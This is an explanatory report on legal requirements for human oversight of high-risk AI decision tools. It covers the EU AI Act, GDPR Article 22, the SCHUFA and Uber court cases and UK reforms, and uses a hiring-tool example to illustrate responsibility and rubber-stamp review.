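# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems and who answers for their decisions

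## What is human oversight, and why is it linked to responsibility?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can step in to reduce the risk of harm. Many laws require some form of it when employers, banks, hospitals or public agencies use AI in decisions about jobs, credit, medical care or benefits. Lawmakers usually want a person involved to stop bad decisions and to make sure that somebody answers for any that go through.

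*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, counts an activity as oversight only where an organisation has given named people the role, trained them for it and built it into its procedures. Under this definition, a colleague who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful but has not carried out oversight, because nobody had arranged for them to check.

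### A hiring example

In an invented case, a software company builds a tool that reads job applicants' CVs and written answers and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, then sells it to a supermarket chain. A recruiter at the chain goes through the applications with the scores beside them and decides whom to interview. One applicant, who spent two years out of work caring for a parent, scores 34. The recruiter confirms the rejection, and the applicant gets an email.

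This tool would be a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The law imposes strict duties on such systems because their use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance lists a very similar system, which scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview. The Commission classes a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters may review and override its recommendations, because the rankings remain a primary input to the decision. *Employment Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement counts towards a lower classification only as a sign that the tool does something minor, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A program that only schedules the interviews would not be subject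 to the strict duties.

The software company is the provider. The European Commission's text of the Act's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the overseer, the person whose job is to monitor the system or review its outputs. Article 3 defines 68 terms, including "importer" and "distributor", but does not define "overseer".

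Many other people influenced the score of 34. An engineer chose the company's past hires as training data. A product manager let career gaps count against applicants. Someone in purchasing chose the tool, and a personnel director decided how many applications a recruiter should process in an hour. These people and the recruiter make up the decision chain, meaning everyone whose acts shape one automated or AI-assisted decision. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that regulators tend to overlook most of this chain. The person at the end is easy to identify and so is a convenient target for rules, but can do only what the system, the available time and the employer allow.

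### In the loop and on the loop

People often say that the recruiter is "in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting them by cause and effect. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default, but they can intervene to prevent, change or override those decisions, or to change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

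A single setting in the hiring tool can determine whether the recruiter is in the loop or on the loop. If no rejection goes out until the recruiter clicks "confirm", the recruiter is in the loop. If rejections go out at six o'clock every evening unless the recruiter stops them, the recruiter is on the loop. When the recruiter is off sick, applications pile up under the first setting, but rejections go out unread under the second. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, which implies that the machine has only slightly more authority under the second. Baum and Laux think this hides a difference in kind, and the opposite results of doing nothing suggest that they are right.

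Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the process. If a hiring tool discards the lowest-scoring half of applicants before a recruiter opens the list, the recruiter is in the loop only for those who remain.

Someone on the loop may also act at different times. The recruiter might watch the day's rejections and halt one before it takes effect. An auditor might read the logs every Friday and have the tool adjusted, which helps future applicants but not someone the chain rejected on Monday. Or the personnel director might set limits in advance, such as never rejecting anyone because of a career gap, and revise them based on the results. Baum and Laux treat all three as ways of being on the loop, though only the recruiter can still stop an individual applicant's rejection.

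A person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even if the sign-off has become rubber-stamping, which is approving a system's outputs without assessing them. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for someone on the loop who is prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Ordinary usage is looser and also counts a recruiter who reviews every score as an overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both in the loop and on it, but they see a conflict between the two positions, because a recruiter who has to get through all the applications is also supposed to notice when something is wrong with them as a whole. One remedy they suggest is to have someone else, at a distance from the daily work, look for patterns across many decisions.

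The terms are Baum and Laux's proposal, and other writers define them differently. Crootof and colleagues, for example, count anyone involved in a particular decision as "in the loop", including people whom Baum and Laux would describe as "on the loop".

### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous. When people ask who was responsible for the rejected application, they may mean any of four things.

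People who ask who is responsible for an outcome may want to know who caused it. Anyone whose act or omission contributed to the outcome is causally responsible, including the engineer who chose the training data and the recruiter who clicked.

People who ask who is responsible for a decision may want to know who deserves blame. On most accounts, a person is morally responsible only if they could have known what was going on and had some control over it. A recruiter who read an applicant's explanation of a two-year gap in employment and ignored it can fairly be blamed, but it is much harder to blame a recruiter who was shown only the AI system's score.

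Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The personnel director is accountable if a regulator can demand the reasons for the rejection and act on a poor answer. The director may owe that explanation even if they never saw the application.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. If the rejection was unlawful discrimination, the supermarket chain may have to pay the applicant, even if none of its staff behaved badly.

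One person can carry all four, such as a sole trader who reads every application and turns someone down out of prejudice. In a long decision chain, they tend to be split among different people. Sometimes it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, yet nobody meets the usual conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers who require a human in the process rarely say what they want the human to do, although adding one looks like an obvious answer to scattered responsibility. They list nine possible roles, which the hiring example can illustrate.

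| Role | What the recruiter would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix scores that are wrong, that miss an applicant's circumstances or that reflect a bias |
| Resilience | Take over, or halt the hiring round, when the tool breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give applicants reasons for the result |
| Dignitary | Make sure that a fellow human has considered the applicant |
| Accountability | Bear the liability or the censure |
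| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the employer has done something about automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a recruiter in work |
| Interface | Pass information between applicants and the tool |

The list is illustrative, and one person often fills several roles at once. Correcting errors is the role most people have in mind, and there is a case for it. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse benefit claimants of fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may not have been like the others, though, and 44 per cent is still a dreadful error rate.

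Each role requires different powers. A recruiter who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to justify decisions needs to understand how the tool reached its score, but doesn't need the power to change it. If the recruiter is there to absorb liability, Crootof and colleagues write, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". A rule that only requires a human to review the decision doesn't specify which role the recruiter has, and employers have little reason to disclose that the role is to absorb liability.

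Preventing harm and keeping someone answerable are separate purposes of human oversight, and an organisation can achieve either without the other. A recruiter who has thirty seconds for each application, sees no reasons for the AI system's scores and has to explain every override to a manager is unlikely to catch a mistake, but the organisation can still name that person as responsible when an applicant complains. M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call someone in this position a "liability sponge". Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", describes a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over, which shields the system and the more distant people who built or bought it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

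Oversight can also be effective when no one answers to the people affected. Suppose an engineer at the software company checks the tool's results each month, notices that it treats people with career gaps unfairly, and fixes the problem. That could spare thousands of applicants an unfair rejection, far more than any recruiter could rescue by hand. But the applicant who scored 34 has never heard of this engineer and has no way to demand an explanation. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that measure the engineer's work is excellent oversight.

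One person can both oversee a system and be responsible for its decisions under fairly demanding conditions. Crootof and colleagues think that a human might legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is a physician who makes the diagnosis using software that only presents information. A person needs much the same things to catch an error, which is why oversight is linked to moral responsibility. Liability and accountability are less closely tied to oversight, because a law can assign them to a company, or to a recruiter with no power at all, whether or not anybody could have prevented the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in human-in-the-loop set-ups are often outside the human's control, and that lawmakers should consider how well a given set-up can work before they assign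 responsibility within it.

### Where the requirement comes from

Lawmakers were already worried about responsibility when they first regulated automated decisions. In 1976, after a scandal over a central database of citizens' records, the French government drafted a ban on fully automated decisions by courts and public bodies. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, recounts that parliament extended the ban to private organisations in the act of 1978, and that a parliamentary report on the bill warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every EU member state, as a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, quotes the European Commission's fear that a human decision-maker would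 give a computer's result too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 kept the rule, with changes, as its Article 22. Meanwhile, the debate over autonomous weapons, which governments took up at expert meetings in Geneva, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven generalised the idea in 2018 with two conditions, which Crick (2026) summarises in *Human rights in the loop*: a system should respond to relevant human reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. In the United States, Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes human-in-the-loop provisions as a significant new trend in bills since 2025, and Washington State has passed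 a law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22, since its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Employers do not yet have to comply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for hiring tools will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

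## What does the EU AI Act require of the human and the organisation?

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. Its first paragraph requires a provider to build a high-risk AI system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The software company in the hiring example must do this before it sells the tool. If the recruiter's screen shows only the number 34 and a "confirm" button, a promise in the contract that someone will check every score doesn't fix the design.

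Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the article as requiring someone who is able to override the system, not merely someone who sits beside it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that regulators will struggle to verify this. They can see that the supermarket chain appointed and trained a recruiter, but will find it much harder to tell whether the recruiter could catch a bad rejection.

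### The aim and the measures

Under *Article 14*(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from ordinary use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For the hiring tool, the main right at stake is equal treatment. One foreseeable misuse would be for a chain's recruiters never to open applications scoring below 50, although the instructions require them to read every application.

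Keeping somebody answerable is not part of the aim of Article 14, and the article contains no rule about who takes the blame when oversight fails. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), adds that purpose in a non-binding guide to the article. It writes that people should never hand over control completely, partly because a human component makes responsibility easier to manage. In the agency's interpretation, final responsibility lies with the people in charge of the system at the provider and the deployer.

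The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider builds some measures into the product where that is technically feasible. For example, the software company could hide the score until the recruiter has opened the application, or hold every rejection for a day. The provider identifies other measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second reader for rejected applicants with career gaps. The Act allows either kind or both. Either way, the provider must identify the measure before the sale, so the software company has to think about how a busy personnel department will use its tool.

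### The five abilities

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the recruiter might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | An account of what the score predicts and where it is unreliable, and a view of results across all applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen prompts about the tendency to follow a score |
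| Interpret the output correctly | The reasons for a 34, and what separates it from a 50 |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to judge an application without the score, to interview someone the tool ranked low, and to withdraw a rejection |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A control that halts the evening's rejections and leaves the applications pending |

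The software company's duty is to enable human oversight. If a recruiter confirms every score for a month, that does not prove the company broke the law, because the scores may have been good, or the recruiter may have had every tool they needed and not used them. Nor does an override button prove that the company complied if the recruiter lacks the information to judge when to use it.

The fourth ability includes leaving the tool out of a particular decision, which the recruiter might do for a job unlike any in the training data. It also includes reversing an output, but once the rejection email has gone out and the chain has filled every interview slot, changing the applicant's status on the screen won't help the applicant.

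What counts as a safe stop depends on the system. One of AESIA's worked examples is a smart insulin pump, which could endanger the patient if it stopped dosing. A hiring tool is easier to stop safely, provided that unprocessed applications are held by default.

None of this requires the recruiter to approve each rejection in advance. In Baum and Laux's terms, an overseer on the loop is enough for the first four paragraphs of Article 14, so a tool that sends rejections at six o'clock unless the recruiter stops it could in principle satisfy those paragraphs. Whether the tool would also satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation's rule on solely automated decisions is a separate legal question.

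### The two-person check

The fifth paragraph does put people in the loop, but only for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A camera that compares shoppers' faces with a database of known shoplifters would be an example, but a gate that compares a traveller's face with their own passport photograph would not, because it only verifies that they are who they claim to be.

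Before a deployer acts on such an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. Even if the supermarket chain could lawfully use the camera, one security guard's agreement with the match would not be enough to remove a customer from the shop. No similar rule applies to the recruiter's hiring tool, which one person may oversee alone.

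EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the check on the ground that it is disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so it is odd that the Act lets legislators relax its most concrete oversight rule there.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

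For the supermarket chain, competence would mean choosing someone who understands the job on offer and roughly what the score measures. Training would cover the tool's known weaknesses. Authority would mean that the recruiter can invite an applicant who scored 34 without first having to persuade a manager. Support is the vaguest of the four. It could plausibly include enough time to read the application and someone to call when the scores look wrong, but Article 26 sets no minimum time. A recruiter with thirty seconds for each application could fairly claim that the chain has not supported them, but it is unknown how a regulator would treat that claim.

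The chain has other duties too. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists following the provider's instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, making sure the input data is relevant and representative, and suspending use when risks or malfunctions appear. So if the chain feeds the tool CVs from a country whose qualifications the tool cannot process, the chain has a problem under Article 26 even if the recruiter is excellent.

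All these duties fall on organisations. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the recruiter personally, and an employer that appoints an overseer keeps its own duties.

Under Article 25, a deployer may also take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies the system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission notes that the last case includes general-purpose AI systems. A personnel department that set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for the design duties in Article 14, which it probably could not meet.

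### Who has to deal with automation bias?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name one. They object that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias appears only in the provider's article, when at least part of it should fall on the organisation using the system. Research has linked automation bias to the design of the interface and the way a system presents information, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and the social environment. The software company controls the interface and the presentation, but the supermarket chain controls or strongly influences most of the other factors.

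Suppose the tool shows a clear warning that people tend to follow scores too readily, and the personnel director then doubles the number of applications that each recruiter must process in an hour. The recruiter may still see and remember the warning, but will probably follow the scores anyway because there is no longer time to check them.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators and courts should close part of this gap by reading the deployer's duty under Article 26 to provide competent, trained and supported overseers together with Article 14. Deployers would then also have to raise awareness of automation bias where they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, and it seems sensible, since it is hard to see what "necessary support" means for someone whose workload makes checking impossible. But a deployer facing a fine would certainly object that Article 26 does not mention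 automation bias.

The software company could also use the instructions for use to set a maximum workload as one of the measures the deployer must carry out, and the chain would then have to respect it. This would legally connect the provider's duty to the causes inside the deployer's organisation. But a company that sells its tool as a way to hire faster has little reason to set a limit that slows recruiters down.

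Being aware of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it. VDE's summary lists "prevention of automation bias" as something oversight must ensure, but Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat this as a duty to print a notice. They argue for a stricter reading, in which the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph obliges providers to take measures that reduce the bias and check that they work.

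A provider worried only about overseers who trust its system too much might design the tool to encourage disagreement. Recruiters would then reject sound scores along with flawed ones, which would harm the chain and the applicants whom the tool had assessed fairly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may tolerate this, since it mentions the error of wrongly following a machine but not that of wrongly ignoring one.

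### Proving that oversight failed

Even under the stricter reading, someone would have to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the recruiter might have rejected the same applicant without any score. Researchers usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for signs that the overseer was not paying attention. Time stamps showing four hundred confirmations in an hour, for example, would be fairly persuasive evidence of inattention.

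A harder problem is that nobody may know what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring tool treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate of 30 per cent is only 75 per cent of the men's rate of 40 per cent, so the result fails the provider's test.

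A recruiter who accepts the list might be deferring to the machine. Or they might reason that one more woman would have made the rates equal, and that such a small difference among 20 people proves very little. The provider's threshold does not bind them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer has to apply EU non-discrimination law, in which courts have relied more on context than on fixed statistical limits. A judge would have to decide what a fair shortlist looked like before deciding whether the recruiter had trusted the tool too much.

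*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether the oversight works. Checklists are cheap and will appeal to everyone involved. They can confirm that an override button exists, but they provide very little evidence of whether a tired recruiter would use it.

### Can a human reviewer take a tool out of the high-risk class?

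All the duties above apply only if the system is high-risk, which gives providers a reason to argue that theirs is not. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use, such as recruitment, if it meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of work a human has already completed, it detects patterns in past human decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review, or it prepares material for a later assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work.

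The hiring tool does not qualify for the exemption because it profiles applicants. The European Commission's draft guidelines also treat assigning a score or ranking as more than a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a case as more than preparation. By contrast, the Commission would exempt a program that only organises CV information into a searchable database. The software company cannot obtain the exemption by selling the CV reader and the scorer as separate modules, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

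Under the draft, human involvement counts only as a sign that a system's task is minor, so a hiring tool does not leave the high-risk class just because a recruiter can overturn every score. This is stricter than Bauer's summary suggests. Bauer reports that adding a person does not take a system out of the class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output, which suggests that a reviewer with real power would take it out. The draft's passages on human involvement and on Article 6(3) contain no such test.

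In some of the Commission's examples, human reviewers have little influence. One background-check tool can exclude applicants before a caseworker opens their file, although human review is formally part of the process. On a ride-hailing platform with nominal human oversight, the algorithm sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission classes both systems as high-risk. If a reviewer cannot overturn a high-risk system's output, the provider or the deployer has probably breached Article 14 or Article 26.

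In the draft, "proper" review under the exemption on past decisions must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must cover the material behind the original human decision as well as the system's result. That partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism that Article 6(3) relies on human review without setting any standard for the reviewer. It does not answer their other criticism, that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify and that the duty on automation bias no longer applies once a system is exempt. Providers must, however, document the assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can reclassify a system and penalise providers that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

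The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. When the draft appeared, separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, presumably including Article 14, were still to come.

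### Dates and standards

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to all the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are finished.

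Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. The supermarket chain could therefore be using an unchanged 2026 hiring tool in 2029 without anyone having to satisfy Article 14, although few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long. The deadline is firmer for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary.

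The technical standard on oversight has changed its number as well as its timetable. AESIA and VDE both refer to EN 18229-1, a planned European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. But the draft of Part 1 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German edition of the Part 3 draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that they can skip the usual formal vote on such drafts if the comment stage goes well.

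The standard matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act once the Commission has published a reference to that standard. The Part 3 draft covers much that Article 14 leaves open. DIN lists clauses on overloaded overseers, on cases where nobody could intervene in real time, on the independence of the two biometric reviewers, and on testing for automation bias. Such testing goes further than a printed warning, and Laux and Ruschemeier had named it as a possible gold standard while doubting that standards bodies would be keen on it. However, DIN describes the document as primarily intended for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so the personnel director who sets the hourly quota is not its main reader, although it includes measures for deployers to carry out.

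### Oversight duties in other laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive is in some respects stricter than the AI Act. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the authority to override them. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this work, which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

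South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems, to provide for human management and supervision. The statute does not list abilities as Article 14(4) does. The government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, lets people appeal an adverse decision on a job, a loan or another serious matter, and the appeal must allow for human review where technically feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so the final duties may differ from the 2024 text.

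Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and has been in effect since 2019. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. The directive would not cover the supermarket chain because it is a private employer.

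## When does a human's involvement count as meaningful in law?

The AI Act requires an organisation to arrange human oversight if its system is high-risk. Under data protection law, human involvement instead helps determine which rules apply, and an organisation that can show enough of it avoids the strictest rules on automated decisions.

### Article 22 and the way out of it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit applications and online recruiting without any human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person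 never invokes it.

An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the CJEU's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling defined this as the procedure and principles actually applied.

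All of this depends on the word "solely". If the recruiter's click on "confirm" counts as involvement, the supermarket chain needs no exception, and the applicant who scored 34 has no right under Article 22 to ask for a human, because a human has supposedly already decided. The chain must still obey the rest of the GDPR and discrimination law. But a few seconds of a recruiter's time cost the chain far less money than a procedure for contesting thousands of rejections, and the log shows the same "confirmed by" entry whether or not the recruiter read anything.

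According to Rijo, the 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities required meaningful involvement, "not a token review". In a 2019 post, the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, summarised the British and European guidance of the time. Reviewers had to weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, not routinely apply it, and they needed the "authority and competence" to go against it. In practice, an organisation is usually the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet this standard, and an outsider may check only after someone complains.

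### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

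The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged this in court. The German judges saw a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal of credit was the only "decision", the rules on automated decisions did not require SCHUFA to explain its score. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

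The CJEU closed the gap in December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first chance to interpret Article 22. It went through the article's three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring did, since it was automated profiling.
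- **The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting firms circumvent Article 22.

This makes the bank employee largely irrelevant to SCHUFA's position. The CJEU did not have to determine whether the employee read the file, because the automated decision had already happened when the score arrived. The ruling depended on how closely the outcome followed the score, which an outsider can measure more easily than a reviewer's state of mind. But the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

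How well the ruling fits the hiring tool depends on who produces the score. SCHUFA sent its scores to separate companies, which then decided whether to sign a contract. If the software company scored applicants itself and the supermarket chain rejected nearly everyone below 50, the two cases would look much alike. If the chain runs the tool, the same organisation produces the score and acts on it, so a court would probably have to look at what the recruiter does.

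### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

In three rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered when a human's involvement counts as meaningful. Drivers had brought the cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to find out how the companies' systems treated them.

In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, records that the drivers received a notice, had no personal contact with Uber and lost significant income. Uber told them that the deactivation was final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The drivers argued that software had made the decision without meaningful human intervention.

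Uber replied that it had a human in the loop. The court rejected this defence and found on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). It concluded that the deactivations were solely automated decisions. The Amsterdam judges reached this conclusion by examining the human stage, whereas the CJEU later found an automated decision before any human became involved.

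The drivers needed this finding because the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic applies to automated decisions. The second Uber case was about how the company matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated average ratings. In the Ola case, drivers asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. A lower court had already found in 2021 that Ola subjected workers to automated decision-making. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of no earlier ruling of that kind, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three appeal rulings, reports that the appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information. The court also refused to let Uber withhold information needed for an explanation by calling it a trade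 secret.

### The 2026 fine and other later cases

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about those decisions. Complaints from 171 French drivers prompted the investigation. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

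Uber has appealed. According to Reuters, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The courts will therefore have to decide whether any human took part. The fine is less useful for judging the harder case, in which a human reviewer exists but does very little.

The Dutch authority had addressed that case in draft guidance in March 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, under the draft, human assessors must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. Other rulings since 2023 have mostly dealt with credit. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 that found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful, and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 that upheld an order against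 a solar company that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The UK's move from prohibition to permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D.

Article 22A puts the idea of a token review into a statutory test, under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. This helps the applicant who scored 34, because the more the outcome depends on a profile, the harder it is to say that the recruiter made the decision.

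Article 22B still restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It also rules out automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance. Other significant automated decisions no longer need one of the three exceptions. Instead, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO, as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

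The change reduces one incentive for nominal review. A British employer can now openly let software reject applicants if it offers the safeguards, whereas an employer in the EU can do so only under an exception. But the safeguards cost money, so employers still have a reason to claim that a recruiter decided. The safeguards also depend largely on rejected applicants knowing their rights and using them. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

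Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare human involvement meaningful or not meaningful in particular kinds of cases. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override button that nobody uses could satisfy that test, but it would not satisfy the ICO's reading of Article 22A.

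### The ICO's tests

In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the regulator sets out what a human should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful. They should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
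- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

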